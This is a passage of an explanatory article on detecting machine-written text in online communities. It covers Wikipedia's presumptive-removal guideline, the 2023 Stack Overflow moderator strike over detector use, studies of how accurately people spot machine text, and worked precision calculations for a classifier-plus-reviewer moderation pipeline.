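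### Removing an editor's work without checking each edit

Checking every sentence against its source takes far longer than generating the text. Therefore, if an editor has added a lot of machine text, a more recent Wikipedia guideline, *Presumptive removal of AI-generated content*, lets volunteers undo a series of that editor's changes without reviewing each one. They may also propose deleting articles that nobody else has contributed to significantly.

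Volunteers can remove an editor's suspected machine-written text only if at least one of four conditions holds: administrators have blocked the editor for AI use, the editor has made no more than five article edits in the past 30 days, the editor has admitted AI use and agreed to the clean-up, or other volunteers have agreed on a noticeboard that removal is appropriate. A blocked editor must first have had time to appeal, usually about a week. The edits must also match, in timing and pattern, other edits that volunteers have judged very likely to be machine-written, which normally excludes edits made before ChatGPT's release.

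An article proposed for deletion in this way stays up for five days, and then an uninvolved administrator checks that the conditions hold. Any editor can reverse a removal, but must first check the content and its sources and take responsibility for them.

Suppose models wrote 80 of the 100 edits that somebody made after starting to use a chatbot. Removing all 100 has a precision of 80%, well below the 95% required for deletion in the earlier table. The rule may still be reasonable, because anyone can restore the 20 human edits, which makes a wrong removal less harmful. But somebody has to do that work, and there may be nobody willing to do it for an obscure article whose author has left.

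### The Stack Overflow dispute

Stack Exchange, the company that runs the programming question-and-answer site Stack Overflow, disagreed with the site's moderators about evidence of machine-written text. The moderators were suspending members for posting ChatGPT answers, sometimes for 30 days at a first offence. On 29 May 2023 the company privately told them to stop relying on detectors (Stack Exchange, 2023).

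The company had tested several detectors on posts from before ChatGPT. The detectors wrongly flagged about 32% of these posts, give or take 6 percentage points. Flagging a post if either of two detectors flagged it raised the rate to around 50%, while requiring several to agree lowered it to about 12%. If two detectors each wrongly flagged 32% of human posts, independently of each other, both would wrongly flag about 10% of them, so the errors may have been close to independent. Even at a 12% false positive rate, about 70% of the flags would be wrong if 5% of posts were machine-written and the detectors caught all of them.

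The company also compared each country's share of suspensions with its share of participation. Members in Pakistan received 3.6 times as many suspensions for using ChatGPT as their participation would suggest, those in Bangladesh 2.7 times and those in the United States 0.6 times. The company attributed these differences to detectors that are biased against non-native English. As a commenter pointed out, people in some countries may have used ChatGPT more. The figures can't be used to distinguish between the two explanations.

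The private policy went much further than banning detectors. Moderators could accept only a member's voluntary admission as evidence, although obviously pasted phrases, such as ChatGPT's statement of its knowledge cutoff, counted as an admission. They had to reject reports based on intuition but could still suspend someone for repeatedly posting poor answers. In the public version, Stack Exchange asked for "a very strict standard of evidence", which it acknowledged would have ruled out most suspensions up to then.

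Stack Exchange moderators went on strike on 5 June. In their open letter (2023), they objected to "a near-total prohibition on moderating AI-generated content", which they feared would let false information and plagiarism spread. IT World Canada's *Stack Overflow moderators strike over limited authority to remove AI-generated content* reported that 15 of Stack Overflow's 24 moderators had joined the strike.

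The company had good evidence against the detectors of 2023 but much weaker evidence against the moderators, who also considered things like the timing of answers. Its survey measured how often software was wrong, and the company excluded the moderators' other methods because it couldn't confirm that they worked.

The two sides settled on 2 August. Moderators could remove a post on the basis of one strong sign that almost never occurs in human posts, or several weaker ones. They would warn members first and suspend only those who continued. Stack Exchange also agreed to test how well moderators recognise machine text. It would show a notice about the ban to people who paste text into the answer box, because many suspended members hadn't known about it. A few days later Stack Exchange formally withdrew the May policy, and its vice-president apologised to moderators who had felt accused of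 racism.

The list of signs is secret at the moderators' request, so that people can't use it to avoid detection. A member whose post is removed therefore can't tell which signs led to the decision. Company staff can ask the moderator, so an appeal can take those signs into account.

Requiring "several weaker signs" is safe only if the signs are independent. Signs that all come from one style, such as "tapestry" and "vibrant", are weaker evidence than the same number of independent signs.

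### How well people recognise machine text

Wikipedia and Stack Overflow both leave the final decision to a person, so it matters how well people can recognize machine-written text. Russell and colleagues paid nine people to judge English non-fiction articles of under 1,000 words, half of them machine-written. The four who rarely used chatbots or didn't use them for writing caught 57% of the machine-written articles and wrongly flagged 52% of the human-written ones, which is close to guessing.

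The other five often used chatbots for writing tasks. With no training, they caught 93% of the machine-written articles in the same set and wrongly flagged about 4% of the human-written ones. The weaker group rated its certainty at 4.0 out of 5, nearly as high as the frequent users' 4.4. A moderator's confidence is therefore a poor guide to their accuracy.

The five experts judged 300 articles in all, over five rounds. Some of the machine-written articles came from newer models, and some came from models told to avoid the habits the experts had described. The experts' majority vote was wrong about only one article, which was machine-written. No detector in the study did better, and only Pangram came close.

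Individual experts were less reliable. On average they caught 87% of machine articles over the five rounds and wrongly flagged 5.6% of human ones. One expert, who took contractions and slang as signs of a person, caught 17% of the articles by OpenAI's o1-pro model and none of those written to avoid detection. Another, who had never used Claude, wrongly flagged 30% of the human articles in the round with Claude's text. The vote worked well partly because the experts looked for different things, such as invented names, unnatural quotations or lists of three.

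These results probably show people at their best. The researchers recruited four of the experts because they resembled one person who had done very well in a trial. The articles were also professionally edited and much longer than a typical comment, and the models date from 2024. Wikipedia's advice page cites a German study in which people recognised only 57% of machine-written and 64% of human-written theses.

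The share of an expert's tags that are wrong depends on how many of the pages they read are machine-written. At the five experts' average error rates, about 6% of tags would be wrong if half the pages were machine-written, and 55% if only 5% were. Wikipedia's WikiProject AI Cleanup guide warns that heavy chatbot users are right about 90% of the time, so an expert who tags ten pages has probably accused one editor falsely. An expert who tags ten pages while browsing Wikipedia at random could falsely accuse five or six.

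### A combined system on 10,000 posts

An expert will make far fewer false accusations if a classifier first picks out the suspicious posts. Suppose the gardening forum combines a search for leftover markers, a classifier and a human reviewer, and 500 of its 10,000 posts are machine-written. The markers and the classifier have the same error rates as in the first example, with the classifier at its original threshold. The reviewer confirms 90% of the machine-written posts and wrongly confirms 5% of the human ones, roughly like one of the experts. The table assumes for now that the errors are independent.

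| Step | Posts checked | Machine posts flagged | Human posts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leftover markers | 10,000 | 15 | 0.1 |
| Classifier, on the rest | 9,985 | 461 | 95 |
| Reviewer, on the classifier's flags | 556 | 415 | 4.8 |

The forum would remove 430 machine posts and about five human ones, a precision of 99%. It would miss 70 machine posts: 24 that the classifier let through and 46 that the reviewer wrongly cleared.

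The marker search adds very little to the number caught, because the classifier would have flagged about 14 of its 15 posts anyway. The search mainly helps by taking those posts out of the reviewer's queue and giving the moderator something to show the member.

The last step, manual review, takes the most work. Russell and colleagues paid $2 an article, which came to $15 to $30 an hour, so each judgement took four to eight minutes, including a written explanation. At that speed, reviewing the 556 posts would take 37 to 74 hours. If the posts are short and the reviewer doesn't write explanations, each might take a minute, for a total of about nine hours. Russell and colleagues doubt that manual review can cope with forum moderation. Without the classifier, though, the reviewer would have to read nearly 10,000 posts.

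The forum could instead use the classifier's higher threshold. The reviewer would then read about 398 posts, and the forum would remove 364 machine posts and less than one human post. This would cut the reading by more than a quarter but miss 136 machine posts instead of 70. A forum with only ten hours for review could skip the threshold, sort the posts by score and have the reviewer start with the highest scores.

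### When the reviewer makes the classifier's mistakes

The 5% error rate was measured on ordinary human articles, but the reviewer in this system sees the 95 human posts that the classifier rated most machine-like. Many of them will also look machine-written to a person. Russell and colleagues' experts often relied on typical chatbot words, and 31% of their explanations for wrongly flagging a human article mentioned vocabulary. The same words can trigger a classifier and will trigger a word-list filter.

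The table shows what happens if the reviewer wrongly confirms 40% of these posts instead of 5%, including on a forum where only 0.5% of posts are machine-written.

| Base rate | Human posts the reviewer wrongly confirms | Human posts removed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 5 | 99% |
| 5% | 40% | 38 | 92% |
| 0.5% | 5% | 5 | 89% |
| 0.5% | 40% | 40 | 52% |

When few posts were machine-written, and the classifier and the human reviewer made some of the same mistakes, people had written almost half of the removed posts, even though both had judged each one to be machine-written.

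Reviewers can also pick up a detector's errors more directly. A reviewer who sees a score of 0.98 before reading the post may look for reasons to agree with it. The forum can hide the score, but that doesn't undo what reviewers have already learned from detectors. According to Stack Exchange's private policy, members had learned what ChatGPT "sounds like" partly from faulty detectors. If so, their intuition would repeat the detectors' errors even when they can't see a score.

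The forum can measure how often the reviewer repeats the classifier's errors. It could run the classifier on 5,000 posts from before ChatGPT, which at a 1% false positive rate would give about 50 wrongly flagged posts. It could then mix these into the review queue with their dates hidden. The share that the reviewer confirms as machine-written is the figure to use in the table.

Evidence that doesn't depend on style is less prone to these errors. Wiki Education's staff compared sentences with their cited sources, a check that a student who writes like a chatbot can still pass by citing correctly. A gardening forum has fewer citations to check, but a moderator can ask a member which copper spray they used and what happened to the leaves.

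Missed posts are harder to measure, because the reviewer never sees the 24 machine posts that the classifier let through. They are scattered among about 9,400 unflagged posts, so a random sample of 400 would contain about one. A reviewer with a 5% error rate would also mistake about 20 human posts in that sample for machine posts, and the forum could not tell which of the 21 was actually machine-written.
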